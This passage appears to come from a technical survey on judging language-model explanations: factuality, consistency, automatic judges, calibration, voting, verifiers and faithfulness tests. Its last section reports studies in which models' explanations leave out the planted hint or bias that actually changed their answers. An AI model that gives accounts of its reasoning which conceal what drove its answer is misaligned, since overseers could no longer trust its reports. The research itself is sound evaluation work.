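Ye and Durrett could use simple rules to check the explanations for their synthetic questions. The models almost always copied the form of the explanations in their exemplars, such as "Ruth is a student and Nadia hangs out with Ruth", so a program could pick out the names, the verb and the profession.

- The explanation is factual if both of its statements appear word for word in the passage.
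- The explanation is consistent if its two statements share a person, the other person is the answer, and the verb and profession match the question.

By these rules, "Peter is a student and Olga agrees with Peter" is factual but inconsistent. Each passage contains exactly one pair of sentences with the right verb and the right profession, so an explanation that is both factual and consistent always comes with the right answer. But a model can also correctly answer Nadia while falsely claiming that she hangs out with Peter.

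Ordinary text is too varied for such rules, so Ye and Durrett read the explanations for the HotpotQA questions themselves. On 100 explanations that they both labelled, their factuality labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On e-SNLI they judged only consistency, because an explanation like "not every person is a girl" relies on common knowledge that the two input sentences neither support nor contradict.

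Longer explanations need a label for every step. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) pass a step only if the source text states or validly implies each of its claims. They call this context faithfulness, but it is much closer to factuality than to faithfulness, since it doesn't concern what produced the model's answer. Two people labelled each step independently, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two had a kappa of 0.82, so even trained people who can see the source disagree about some steps.

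### How often explanations were factual and consistent

One HotpotQA question asks how many chapters the most famous manga by Yōko Shōji has. InstructGPT named the right series but said it has 64 chapters, a number the passage gives for a different title. The answer, 64, follows from the explanation, but the explanation is nonfactual. Another question asks whether George Atzerodt or Andrew Johnson was older. InstructGPT correctly gave their birth years as 1835 and 1808 but then answered Atzerodt, so the explanation is factual but inconsistent with the answer.

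The table gives Ye and Durrett's results in percent. The last column is the share of questions with either a right answer and a factual explanation or a wrong answer and a nonfactual one. Each row comes from a single set of exemplars, so the accuracies differ slightly from the averages given earlier.

| Model and task | Format | Accuracy | Factual | Consistent | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, synthetic | Explain-then-predict | 58.4 | 72.8 | 64.8 | 66.5 |
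| InstructGPT, synthetic | Predict-then-explain | 54.8 | 51.6 | 95.2 | 89.6 |
| InstructGPT, HotpotQA | Explain-then-predict | 62.0 | 79.6 | 91.2 | 80.0 |
| InstructGPT, HotpotQA | Predict-then-explain | 54.0 | 69.2 | 82.0 | 77.6 |
| InstructGPT, e-SNLI | Predict-then-explain | 62.0 | – | 98.8 | – |
| OPT, synthetic | Explain-then-predict | 30.0 | 77.2 | 47.2 | 45.6 |
| OPT, synthetic | Predict-then-explain | 39.6 | 64.0 | 81.2 | 69.2 |
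| GPT-3, synthetic | Explain-then-predict | 46.8 | 59.2 | 64.8 | 66.8 |
| GPT-3, synthetic | Predict-then-explain | 52.4 | 52.4 | 83.2 | 78.4 |
| text-davinci-002, synthetic | Explain-then-predict | 86.0 | 91.6 | 85.2 | 91.2 |
| text-davinci-002, synthetic | Predict-then-explain | 81.6 | 83.2 | 96.4 | 95.8 |

When the model gave its answer first, its explanations were nearly always consistent with that answer but often false. InstructGPT's explanations on the synthetic task were consistent 95.2% of the time but factual only 51.6%. Even at its best, text-davinci-002 made a false statement in about one explanation in twelve, though the passages were only eight short sentences long.

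On the synthetic task, explaining first made the explanations more factual but less consistent, probably in part because of how the exemplars were worded. Each passage mentions two people with the right profession, and the explanation starts by naming one of them. If the model names the wrong student, it can only continue with a true statement with the wrong verb or a false statement with the right one. When Ye and Durrett reversed the order of the statements ("Nadia hangs out with Ruth and Ruth is a student"), InstructGPT's consistency rose from 64.8% to 97.6%, while its factuality fell from 72.8% to 53.6%. These rates therefore depend heavily on the prompt as well as the model.

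### How closely factuality tracks right answers

From the percentages in a row of the table, we can work out how many right and wrong answers had factual explanations. Take InstructGPT on the synthetic task with predict-then-explain. Of its 250 answers, 137 were right, and 129 of its explanations were factual. The two matched on 224 questions and differed on 26. If $n$ answers were right and had factual explanations, then

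$$(137 - n) + (129 - n) = 26$$

so $n = 120$, and the rest follows by subtraction.

| | Factual | Nonfactual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 120 | 17 | 137 |
| Wrong answer | 9 | 104 | 113 |
| Total | 129 | 121 | 250 |

The answer was right 93% of the time when the explanation was factual (120 of 129) and 14% of the time when it wasn't (17 of 121). The nine factual explanations that came with wrong answers must all have been inconsistent, since an explanation that is both factual and consistent guarantees the right answer.

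The same calculation gives a weaker link elsewhere. On the HotpotQA questions with explain-then-predict, InstructGPT was right 76% of the time when its explanation was factual (152 of 199) and 6% of the time when it wasn't (3 of 51). A false explanation was therefore an even stronger sign of a wrong answer than in the previous case, but a factual one was a much weaker sign of a right answer, since 62% of all the answers were right. On the synthetic task with explain-then-predict, the model was right 67% of the time when its explanation was factual and 35% of the time when it wasn't. Sixty of the wrong answers had explanations that were true but irrelevant.

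These percentages also depend on how hard the questions are. Ye and Durrett chose the HotpotQA questions so that a model had answered half of them correctly in a trial run. On easier questions, a factual explanation would come with a correct answer more often.

Consistency was generally a poorer guide than factuality to whether an answer was right. On e-SNLI, it matched accuracy 62.0% of the time, which is no better than assuming every answer is right. Where factuality tracks accuracy, a developer can use it to decide which answers to trust (see "Using explanations to accept, reject or reweight answers").

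### What people's ratings measure

Most human evaluations measure plausibility, meaning whether an explanation justifies the answer. In *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts* (2021), Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues built the FEB benchmark from four datasets with human explanations. The tasks are language inference, commonsense questions, spotting the more nonsensical of two sentences, and classifying posts as offensive or not. For each model and task, three raters judged 360 explanations by answering "yes", "weak yes", "weak no" or "no", scored as 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

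On a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-3's explanations averaged 50.6 and the human ones 76.3, a gap of 25.7 points. (The paper's conclusion gives 27.7, which doesn't match its own scores.) GPT-3's scores varied widely. Its explanations scored 92.7 on inoffensive posts, where a stock sentence was enough, but only 27.1 on entailment pairs in e-SNLI, which people also found hard to explain. More accurate models didn't always give better explanations. On the nonsense task, a smaller model, UnifiedQA-3B, was right 89.0% of the time and GPT-3 only 74.0%, but UnifiedQA-3B's explanations scored 33.4 and GPT-3's scored 42.2.

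In apparent contradiction, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021), in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, found that raters often preferred GPT-3's explanations to those of crowd workers. Raters saw a question, its right answer and two explanations, and chose between the explanations. GPT-3's explanations were answer-conditioned, because its prompt included the right answer. The explanations in the prompt's exemplars came from either the dataset or the researchers. CoS-E and ECQA are two sets of human explanations for the same collection of commonsense questions. Each cell gives the percentage of comparisons that GPT-3 won, then the percentage that the crowd workers won. The rest were ties.

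| Dataset | Crowd explanations in the prompt | Researchers' explanations in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 44.8 / 20.3 | 78.9 / 7.2 |
| ECQA | 34.4 / 52.7 | 45.7 / 44.5 |
| e-SNLI | 24.8 / 63.6 | 40.7 / 49.6 |

The two studies are compatible. GPT-3's clearest win was over CoS-E, whose explanations are often ungrammatical. Marasović and colleagues left CoS-E out of FEB because it was too noisy. In both studies, human explanations did better than generated ones on e-SNLI. The ECQA result improved when the researchers wrote the exemplars, whereas GPT-3's exemplars in FEB came from the datasets. Raters may also prefer an explanation that is still poor. All three raters accepted GPT-3's explanation for only 46.3% of the commonsense questions and 31.5% of the inference pairs.

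Neither study establishes that explanations are factual, partly because the raters saw few explanations of wrong answers. FEB's raters judged only explanations of correct answers, and Wiegreffe and colleagues gave GPT-3 the correct answer. Both choices make the ratings easier to interpret, since people tend to rate an explanation lower when they disagree with the answer. But in the two-by-two table above, 104 of the 121 nonfactual explanations came with wrong answers.

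Raters also respond to other qualities. Wiegreffe and colleagues had them score separate attributes and found that acceptability correlated at 0.31 with grammar, 0.22 with support for the answer and 0.17 with factuality. The last figure may understate the importance of factuality, because raters considered most of GPT-3's explanations factual, so their factuality scores varied little. Still, raters can approve a fluent explanation that is false. For example, the claim that Shōji's manga has 64 chapters looks fine to anyone who doesn't check the passage. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which people often found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong.

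An explanation can be true and convincing even when the answer is wrong. *ZARA* (Chen, Yen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a question about a man who needs to catch a flight but stays on an object made for people to relax in. The expected answer is "bed", but a model answered "couch" and explained that a couch is an object made for humans to relax in. Plausible explanations accompanied right answers more often than wrong ones. On all four FEB tasks, answers were much more likely to be right when people judged their explanations plausible.

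### Automatic judges and their errors

Reading explanations by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. Chen and colleagues used language inference to test whether an explanation justifies an answer. On the nonsense task, suppose the model picks "I drove my computer to the gas station" and explains that you can't drive a computer. The explanation becomes the premise and the chosen sentence the hypothesis. If an entailment model, which is trained on language inference, labels the pair a contradiction, the explanation supports the choice. They averaged the scores of three such models, none of which was trained on examples from FEB.

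This method tests something like consistency, not factuality. Because the explanation is in the premise, the entailment model doesn't check whether it is true, and a false explanation will pass if it supports the answer. A factuality test must use the source passage as the premise and the explanation as the hypothesis.

Language models can act as judges for either purpose, and they are fairly good at checking single claims against a source. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three models agreed with human annotators on 80% to 95% of claims. GPT-5.2 flagged as unsupported 12 claims that one annotator considered supported, while Grok 4.1 Fast was more lenient and missed 7 unsupported claims that the other annotator caught.

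Automatic judges make more errors on harder cases. Pham and colleagues built their test set from explanations on which three automatic judges had disagreed. They scored other judges by F1, which balances false alarms against misses and has a maximum of 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 81.5, GPT-5.4 scored 78.5, and the small Llama 3.1 8B scored 45.8. Gemma 4 31B fell from 77.5 to 68.8 when its instructions didn't list the kinds of error to look for.

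More troubling, a correct final answer can sway a model's judgment of the reasoning. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to mathematical problems and spoiled the reasoning but kept the answer. They removed a premise from the question, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step, or replaced the argument with a circular one. Nine reasoning models then graded the solutions from 0 to 3, with instructions to give 3 only to flawless reasoning.

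All nine models could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems, but the share of spoiled solutions they marked down ranged from 25.2% for OpenAI's o1 to 83.4% for Claude Fable 5. People caught 74.5%, although their problems all came from the easier GSM8K. Some of the failures are debatable, since a grader might reasonably fill in a missing step, and people also did little better than chance on those. Other failures are clearer. In one problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The circular solution asserted that he has 20 trucks because of a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited it with an equation that it didn't contain.

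Sun and colleagues call this an answer confirmation bias. The judge often solves the problem itself and accepts flawed reasoning when the answers match. In open-weight models, the researchers replaced the internal activations for a valid final answer with those for an invalid one, which often changed the verdict. Hiding the answer key from the judge is not enough, because a strong judge can work out the answer.

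In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) hid the answer key from their judge, which looked for solutions that used shortcuts, such as guessing or numerical search, instead of the derivation that a science problem was meant to test. On 300 solutions that experts had labelled, the judge agreed with them 75.4% of the time. It flagged 32.4% of the solutions and the experts flagged 35.2%, but it found only 61% of the experts' cases, so about a third of its flags must have been on solutions that the experts had passed. Such a judge can estimate the overall rate of shortcuts fairly well and still be unreliable on any single explanation.

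Using several judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of human-rights cases, the judges followed a shared pattern that didn't match human judgment. Reliability also varies by criterion. When judges assessed explanations of software failures in *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), they agreed well with people about causes, but passed about 90% of explanations for brevity, while people passed 58%. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), where models graded real students' mathematical reasoning, no model matched the expert's grade exactly more than 38% of the time. Before relying on a judge, a developer should compare it with human labels on the same task, using a sample that includes right answers with bad explanations.

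### Explanations from newer models

Newer models' explanations still contain claims that the source text doesn't support. Pham and colleagues gave ten models source texts and questions, and asked for step-by-step reasoning with citations. In the 437 explanations that people labelled, the share of steps that failed ranged from 16.1% for Gemma 4 31B to 58.1% for GPT-4o-mini, with Gemini 3 Flash at 30.8%. Open-weight models with 27 to 35 billion parameters did better than those with 7 to 14 billion, averaging 23.8% against 43.7%. On questions that require linking facts from several passages, as HotpotQA's do, the most common error was a claim with no support in the text.

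These error rates are not typical, because the test set consists of cases on which the automatic judges disagreed. We also can't compare them directly with the 20% of InstructGPT's explanations on HotpotQA that were nonfactual, because that figure counts whole explanations instead of steps. The results therefore show that the problem persists, but not whether it has become rarer. The ten models also didn't include the largest ones from Google or OpenAI. More reasoning doesn't reliably fix the problem, since it gives a model more opportunities for error. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) cites several studies in which long reasoning introduced unsupported claims or amplified early mistakes.

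The link between false explanations and wrong answers may also have weakened. In GRACE, 49.5% of the explanations with at least one failed step still came with the right answer, compared with 6% of InstructGPT's nonfactual explanations on HotpotQA. The selection of hard cases could explain some of this difference, and one bad step among four or five may not affect the answer. But developers can't assume that a false statement is still as strong a sign of a wrong answer as it was in 2022.

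Right answers from the strongest models can also lack a proper derivation. Ren and colleagues found shortcuts in 8.2% to 44.1% of correct science answers, depending on the frontier model, including 21.0% for GPT-5.5 and 11.0% for Kimi K3. Shortcuts were rare (2.2%) on common problems but frequent (37.4%) on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

An explanation can take a shortcut and still be reliable. One problem gave the product of six consecutive primes, a 32-digit number, and asked for the primes. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tested nearby numbers until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it avoids the number theory that the problem was meant to test. Yet a number has only one prime factorisation, so the search proves the answer, and the explanation is factual and consistent. Lucky guesses are a more serious problem,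 especially when they become training data (see "How flawed explanations affect the models trained on them").

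## Using explanations to accept, reject or reweight answers

A false explanation can still be useful, because it warns that the answer may be wrong. The likelihood ratio measures how much such evidence tells us:

$$\Lambda = \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{the answer is right})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{the answer is wrong})}$$

Evidence multiplies the odds that the answer is right by its likelihood ratio $\Lambda$, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. For InstructGPT on the synthetic task with predict-then-explain, a factual explanation multiplied the odds by 11, and a nonfactual one divided them by about 7. On the HotpotQA questions with explain-then-predict, a factual explanation doubled the odds, and a nonfactual one divided them by about 26.

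Ye and Durrett used this signal to reject answers, to adjust the probabilities of labels, and to decide when the model should abstain.

### Rejecting an answer and trying the next one

On the synthetic task, rejection needs no training and no extra labels. OpenAI's interface returned up to five candidate answers, and InstructGPT explained each one after giving it. A program went through the candidates in order and accepted the first whose explanation consisted of two statements that appear word for word in the passage. This raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%. Neither RoBERTa nor the similar model DeBERTa passed 50% after training on 16 examples.

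Suppose the model's first answer to the question about Nadia is Simon, because "Victor is a student and Simon hangs out with Victor". In the passage, Victor is a plumber, so the program rejects Simon without needing the right answer. But it would accept Olga with the explanation "Peter is a student and Olga agrees with Peter", because that explanation is factual, even though it is inconsistent.

Rejection also fails if the right answer isn't among the candidates. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, used three open reasoning models to sample 16 solutions to each of 150 competition problems. The most common answer was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the right answer was among the 16 only 43% of the time.

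### Scoring explanations by word overlap

Explanations of ordinary text rarely repeat it word for word, so Ye and Durrett approximated factuality by counting shared words. For HotpotQA, they compared each sentence $E^{(i)}$ of the explanation with every paragraph $P$ of the passage and kept the best match. The explanation's score $v$ is that of its worst sentence:

$$v = \min_i \max_P \frac{|E^{(i)} \cap P|}{|E^{(i)}|}$$

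Here is a simplified version of the passage about Yōko Shōji's manga:

> Kodansha published Seito Shokun in 24 chapters.
>
> Yōko Shōji is a manga artist best known for Seito Shokun.
>
> Kodansha published Pedro Rubens in 64 chapters.

An explanation might begin "Yōko Shōji's most famous manga is Seito Shokun". Six of that sentence's eight words (ignoring the possessive ending) appear in the second paragraph, so it scores 0.75. The next sentence might be "Kodansha published Seito Shokun in 24 chapters". All seven of its words appear in the first paragraph, so it scores 1. The whole explanation gets the lower score, 0.75.

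Changing 24 to 64 makes the second sentence false, but six of its seven words still match the passage, so its score falls only to 0.86. The score of the whole explanation doesn't fall, because the first sentence still has the lowest overlap. That sentence is true and loses points only because it has "most famous" where the passage has "best known". A wrong number lowers the score more in a shorter sentence. If the second sentence were "Seito Shokun has 64 chapters", the explanation would score 0.60, against 0.75 with the right number. Ye and Durrett call overlap a weak signal and suggest that a good entailment model could do better.

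### Adjusting the probabilities of labels

A calibrator is a small model that adjusts another model's confidence or answer using extra signals. For e-SNLI, Ye and Durrett's calibrator takes InstructGPT's probabilities for the three labels, $p$, and the share of the explanation's words that appear in the premise, $v$, and computes new probabilities:

$$p' = \mathrm{softmax}(W[p; v] + b)$$

Here $[p; v]$ is a list of four numbers, $W$ and $b$ together hold fifteen weights, and softmax turns the three resulting scores into probabilities. The label with the highest new probability becomes the answer. To train the weights, Ye and Durrett ran the prompt on further labeled examples, which needed no human-written explanations.

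The calibrator therefore used more labels than the prompt alone, and the extra labels could have raised accuracy even without the explanations. A second calibrator that used only $p$ separates the effect of the labels from that of the explanations. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the label counts include the 32 exemplars.

| Prompt and calibrator | 32 labels | 64 | 96 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
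| Bare answers, none | 56.8 | – | – | – |
| Bare answers, probabilities only | 61.9 | 62.4 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| Predict-then-explain, none | 59.4 | – | – | – |
| Predict-then-explain, probabilities only | 64.4 | 65.4 | 65.4 | 65.4 |
| Predict-then-explain, probabilities and overlap | 64.2 | 65.8 | 67.6 | 68.5 |

Of the 11.7-point gain from 56.8% to 68.5%, 2.6 points came from explanations in the exemplars, 6.0 from calibrating the probabilities, and 3.1 from the overlap score. So about half of the gain required no explanations. The overlap score added nothing with 32 labels, and even its 3.1-point gain is less than one standard error by the unpaired calculation for 250 questions. Using the extra labels to pick exemplars similar to each test question reached 58.9%, less than either calibrator.

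It's also unclear whether the overlap score detects bad explanations here. In the formula, $v$ shifts each label's score by an amount that doesn't depend on which label InstructGPT scored highest. Low overlap therefore shifts predictions toward the same labels every time, rather than away from the model's own answer, so the gain must come from a link between overlap and particular labels.

### Abstaining when confidence is low

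For HotpotQA, the calibrator combines the answer's probability with the overlap score into one measure of confidence, without changing the answer. The model can then leave the questions with the lowest confidence unanswered.

To evaluate this, Ye and Durrett ranked the questions by confidence, computed accuracy on the most confident fraction of them, and averaged it over all fractions, which gives the area under the coverage-accuracy curve. Suppose a model answers four questions and gets only its third most confident answer wrong. Its accuracy is 100% on the top one and the top two, 67% on the top three and 75% on all four, which averages 85%. If its most confident answer had been the wrong one instead, the average would have been 48%.

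The area was 59.6 with bare answers, 64.4 with explain-then-predict, and 68.8 once Ye and Durrett added a calibrator trained with 64 labels. Their text reports a total gain of 7 points, but their table shows 9.2. The gain from explain-then-predict reflects more correct answers rather than better ranking, since accuracy rose by about as much, from 53.2% to 58.2%.

The second step, of 4.4 points, comes from the explanations. A calibrator that used only one probability per question could rescale the probabilities, but it would not change the ranking or the area as long as higher probabilities still meant more confidence. The labels contribute only by setting the weight of the overlap score. Another calibrator used the same 64 labels but replaced the overlap score with RoBERTa's internal representation of the text, and it reached 66.1.

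The calibrator achieved about a third of the possible improvement over a random ranking. If a model has accuracy $a$, a random ranking gives an area of $a$ on average and a perfect one gives $a(1 - \ln a)$. For an accuracy of 58.2%, these areas are 58.2 and 89.7.

Developers can also ask a model how confident it is, but its stated confidence isn't always more accurate after it explains its reasoning. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence and its accuracy on logic questions grew from 0.341 before it solved them to 0.472 afterwards. Training may help, since the model in *CALIBER* (2026) learned to update its confidence after reasoning, and the change was more favourable for right answers than for wrong ones.

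### Voting over several explanations

Self-consistency samples $N$ explanations with some randomness and returns the most common answer:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[y_i = y]$$

Voting over sampled answers needs no labels, and it uses the explanations only to reach those answers, ignoring their content. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an early result in which voting over 40 samples raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. Voting can succeed even when only 30% of the samples are right, as long as no single wrong answer is as common.

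A model tends to repeat its mistakes, so its sampled answers are often not independent votes. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) estimates the effective number of votes as $N / (1 + (N-1)\rho)$, where $N$ is the number of samples and $\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.3, eight samples count as only 2.6 independent ones. If the model's most likely answer is wrong, more samples make the wrong majority larger. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found this on hard science problems, and could not identify the affected problems in advance from either the level of agreement or the model's uncertainty about each word.

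Reasoning makes wrong answers match more often. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared Alibaba's Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem matched was 0.38 without reasoning and 0.51 with it. However, reasoning also reduced the number of problems that the models mostly got wrong, so voting didn't become less useful overall.

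One refinement is to give better explanations more weight. *Cycles of Thought* (2024) weighted sampled explanations by their logical consistency with the question. But Althoubi tested seven confidence-weighted methods with eight models on five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations beat plain voting by a statistically significant margin. In one Qwen3 model, a high answer probability indicated a right answer with reasoning off but a wrong one with reasoning on, so a calibrator trained in one mode could make results worse in the other.

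*SupportChain* (Gu, 2026) had more success with a method much like Ye and Durrett's calibrator. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model splits a question into steps and supports each step with a sentence quoted from a passage. A logistic regression then estimates the probability $r$ that an attempt is right from 16 features, such as whether the last step's answer matches the final answer. The method combines the estimates for attempts that agree into a support score, $1 - \prod(1 - r)$. Two agreeing attempts with $r = 0.3$ have a combined support of 0.51, so a single attempt with $r = 0.8$ outweighs them.

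On MuSiQue, this method scored 3.4 points higher than majority voting on F1, a measure of word overlap with the expected answer. On HotpotQA, the two methods scored the same. 100 labelled questions were enough to train the regression. Support also helped decide when to abstain. Answering only the half of the questions with the highest support raised F1 from 63.0 to 84.7 on MuSiQue and from 78.0 to 85.2 on HotpotQA.

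### Verifiers that read the explanations

A verifier reads a solution and judges whether it is right. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared prompted verifiers with voting on the same four samples from small models (4 to 12 billion parameters). JEEBench, the hardest of its three benchmarks, uses questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The figures are accuracies in percent.

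| How the answer was chosen | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 88.5 | 56.4 | 24.0 |
| The small model checks its own solutions on a form | 85.1 | 54.1 | 21.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b checks them on the same form | 93.5 | 62.3 | 27.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b judges them freely | 94.1 | 66.0 | 36.7 |
| Best possible choice among the four | 94.5 | 68.8 | 41.8 |

The form made the verifier quote the problem and check each condition that a solution relied on. The verifier was less accurate with the form than when it judged freely. The choice of verifier mattered more than the form. Small models that checked their own work did worse than a plain vote, while gpt-oss-120b did better. Half of the problems were altered versions that gpt-oss-120b had helped to select by solving them, which could have favoured it, but it also beat voting on the unaltered half.

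The likelihood ratio explains why self-checking failed. On a development set from GSM8K, an answer with three of the four votes was right 77.8% of the time, and an answer with one vote was right 9.7% of the time. The odds are therefore 3.5 and 0.11, so a verifier's approval must have a ratio above about 32 to justify choosing the answer with one vote over the answer with three. On GSM8K, gpt-oss-120b's approval had a ratio of 47.5, while the small models' approval of their own solutions had a ratio of 1.6.

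Anyone who has a stronger model should first test how well it answers the questions by itself, which Agrawal and colleagues didn't do. When Ma and Zhang used a stronger model to correct the weakest model's votes, the combination was less accurate than a vote among the stronger model's own eight answers.

Developers can also train a verifier to choose among a model's answers. In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026), when the candidates included both right and wrong answers, a verifier cut the error rate from 24.7% to 3.1% on Countdown, a number puzzle. On GSM8K, it was hardly better than voting.

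### Wrong answers with well-grounded explanations

The overlap score works because InstructGPT tends to invent facts when it gets an answer wrong. If a model's explanations are nearly always grounded in the text, groundedness can't separate right answers from wrong ones. In Gu's system, 95% to 99% of the steps quoted a sentence that appears in the cited passage, and removing every feature about quotes from the regression did not reduce accuracy. The most useful features recorded whether the attempt completed its steps and whether the last step agreed with the final answer. Agreement between the last step and the answer is a form of consistency, which was a poorer guide than groundedness for InstructGPT.

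A strong model may also answer correctly from memory and cite the wrong evidence. In *PageRecall*, Chauhan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 answer multiple-choice questions about research papers and then check each answer against the pages it cited. The pages supported 25 answers, of which 22 were right, but 15 of the 16 unsupported answers were right too. Withholding the unsupported answers would have cut the share of questions answered correctly from 90.2% to 53.7%. The checker in *StepGap* (2026) found gaps in the evidence for 56 of 69 wrong answers to multi-step questions, but also for 12 of 13 right ones. Both samples are small, but neither suggests that missing evidence still indicates a wrong answer.

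Verifiers can instead look for errors in the reasoning, but these are harder to find when a stronger model wrote the solution. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found that Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Even if it had accepted every right solution, it would have been 3.1 times as likely to approve a right solution as a wrong one from Llama, and only 1.2 times as likely for Qwen3. Strong models tend to carry an early mistake through an otherwise coherent argument, which is harder to detect than the self-contradictions common in weak models' solutions.

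A strong enough verifier can still tell correct steps from incorrect ones. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses expert labels for 1,860 steps in olympiad solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. It scores verifiers from 0 to 100 on accepting correct steps and rejecting incorrect ones, with a heavy penalty for doing well at only one of these. GPT-5 scored 85.8, gpt-oss-120b 74.6 and GPT-4.1 24.7. The weaker verifiers accepted nearly every step. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a leading trained verifier, scored 78.3 at finding the first error on an older benchmark and 37.3 on this one.

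Missing steps are particularly hard for models to detect. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on flawed explanations of judgments about images. Depending on the model, they detected 70% to 94% of contradictions and 50% to 88% of fabrications, but only 30% to 68% of omissions. Every sentence in an explanation can be true even when a step is missing, so checking each sentence against the source would not reveal the flaw.

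## Testing whether explanations reflect how the answer was reached

An explanation can pass every check described so far and still be unfaithful. For example, a model may correctly explain why the answer is Nadia but have chosen her because of her position in the passage. Rereading the text won't reveal this. An explanation can also be unfaithful when the prompt gives away the answer and the model only has to justify it (see "How flawed explanations affect the models trained on them").

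An explanation can be unfaithful even when the answer is right. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) contains 790 right answers whose step-by-step explanations are labeled for faithfulness. Of those explanations, 185 (23%) are labeled unfaithful, and a filter that only checks whether the answer is correct would keep all of them.

Researchers run experiments to test whether an explanation reflects how the model reached its answer. They change the input and check whether the explanation mentions the change, change the explanation and check whether the answer changes, or use the explanation to predict how the model will answer another question.

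### Changing the input

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, planted a pattern in few-shot prompts for GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. The test works like this:

1. Reorder the options in every exemplar so that the right one is always "(A)".
2. Ask a new question to which (A) is the wrong answer, and have the model explain before it answers.
3. Ask the same question after exemplars without the pattern.
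4. Where the pattern has drawn the model to (A), read the explanation to see whether it mentions the pattern.

In another version, the user suggested a wrong answer. Biases of this kind lowered average accuracy across 13 tasks by as much as 36 percentage points. Turpin and colleagues reviewed 426 explanations for biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias. The others justified the wrong answer on other grounds, for instance by exploiting an ambiguity in the question. Models were still biased when they reasoned step by step, and without exemplars, this reasoning could make them more susceptible to the bias than answering immediately.

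Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) ran similar tests on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor favours one option, and examined the cases where the model switched to the hinted option. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Models without training in long reasoning generally did worse, so there had been some progress since 2023. Still, most explanations left out the hint that had changed the answer.

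Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, object that a model may not recognise the planted feature, and so shouldn't be expected to report it. That is a fair point about whether the model is hiding anything, but the explanation misleads the reader equally in either case.

A second objection is that Anthropic's test scores only the cases where the hint influenced the answer, as Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. A model that mentioned every hint, whether or not it mattered, would get a perfect score.

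### Comparing mentions with influence

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) starts from the idea that a useful explanation mentions what affected the answer and leaves out what didn't. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) measure this by inserting a random adjective or adverb into a question, discarding insertions that sound unnatural, and running the model again in a fresh session. They then record whether the answer changed and whether the new explanation contains the inserted word.

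Two of Siegel and colleagues' examples come from Qwen2.5-72B on e-SNLI. In the first, a teacher warns her students about their behaviour in a museum, and the hypothesis is that she wants her class to enjoy the trip. The model answered "neutral". When the word "exultantly" was added to describe the class enjoying the trip, the model switched to "contradiction", and its explanation used the word. In the second, a man sweeps the ground while someone enters a building, and the hypothesis is that the man is outdoors. Calling the building "greyish" changed the model's answer from "neutral" to "entailment". Siegel and colleagues count the new explanation as unfaithful because it said only that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors and didn't mention "greyish".

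Their score is the Phi-CCT, short for phi-correlational counterfactual test. It is the correlation, over many insertions, between the answer changing and the explanation mentioning the inserted word. Suppose that 100 insertions turn out as follows:

| | Mentioned | Omitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the answer | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Didn't change it | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 28 | 72 | 100 |

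For a table like this, the correlation is the product of the two agreeing cells minus the product of the two disagreeing ones, divided by the square root of the product of the four totals:

$$\phi = \frac{12 \times 64 - 8 \times 16}{\sqrt{20 \times 80 \times 28 \times 72}} = \frac{640}{1796} \approx 0.36$$

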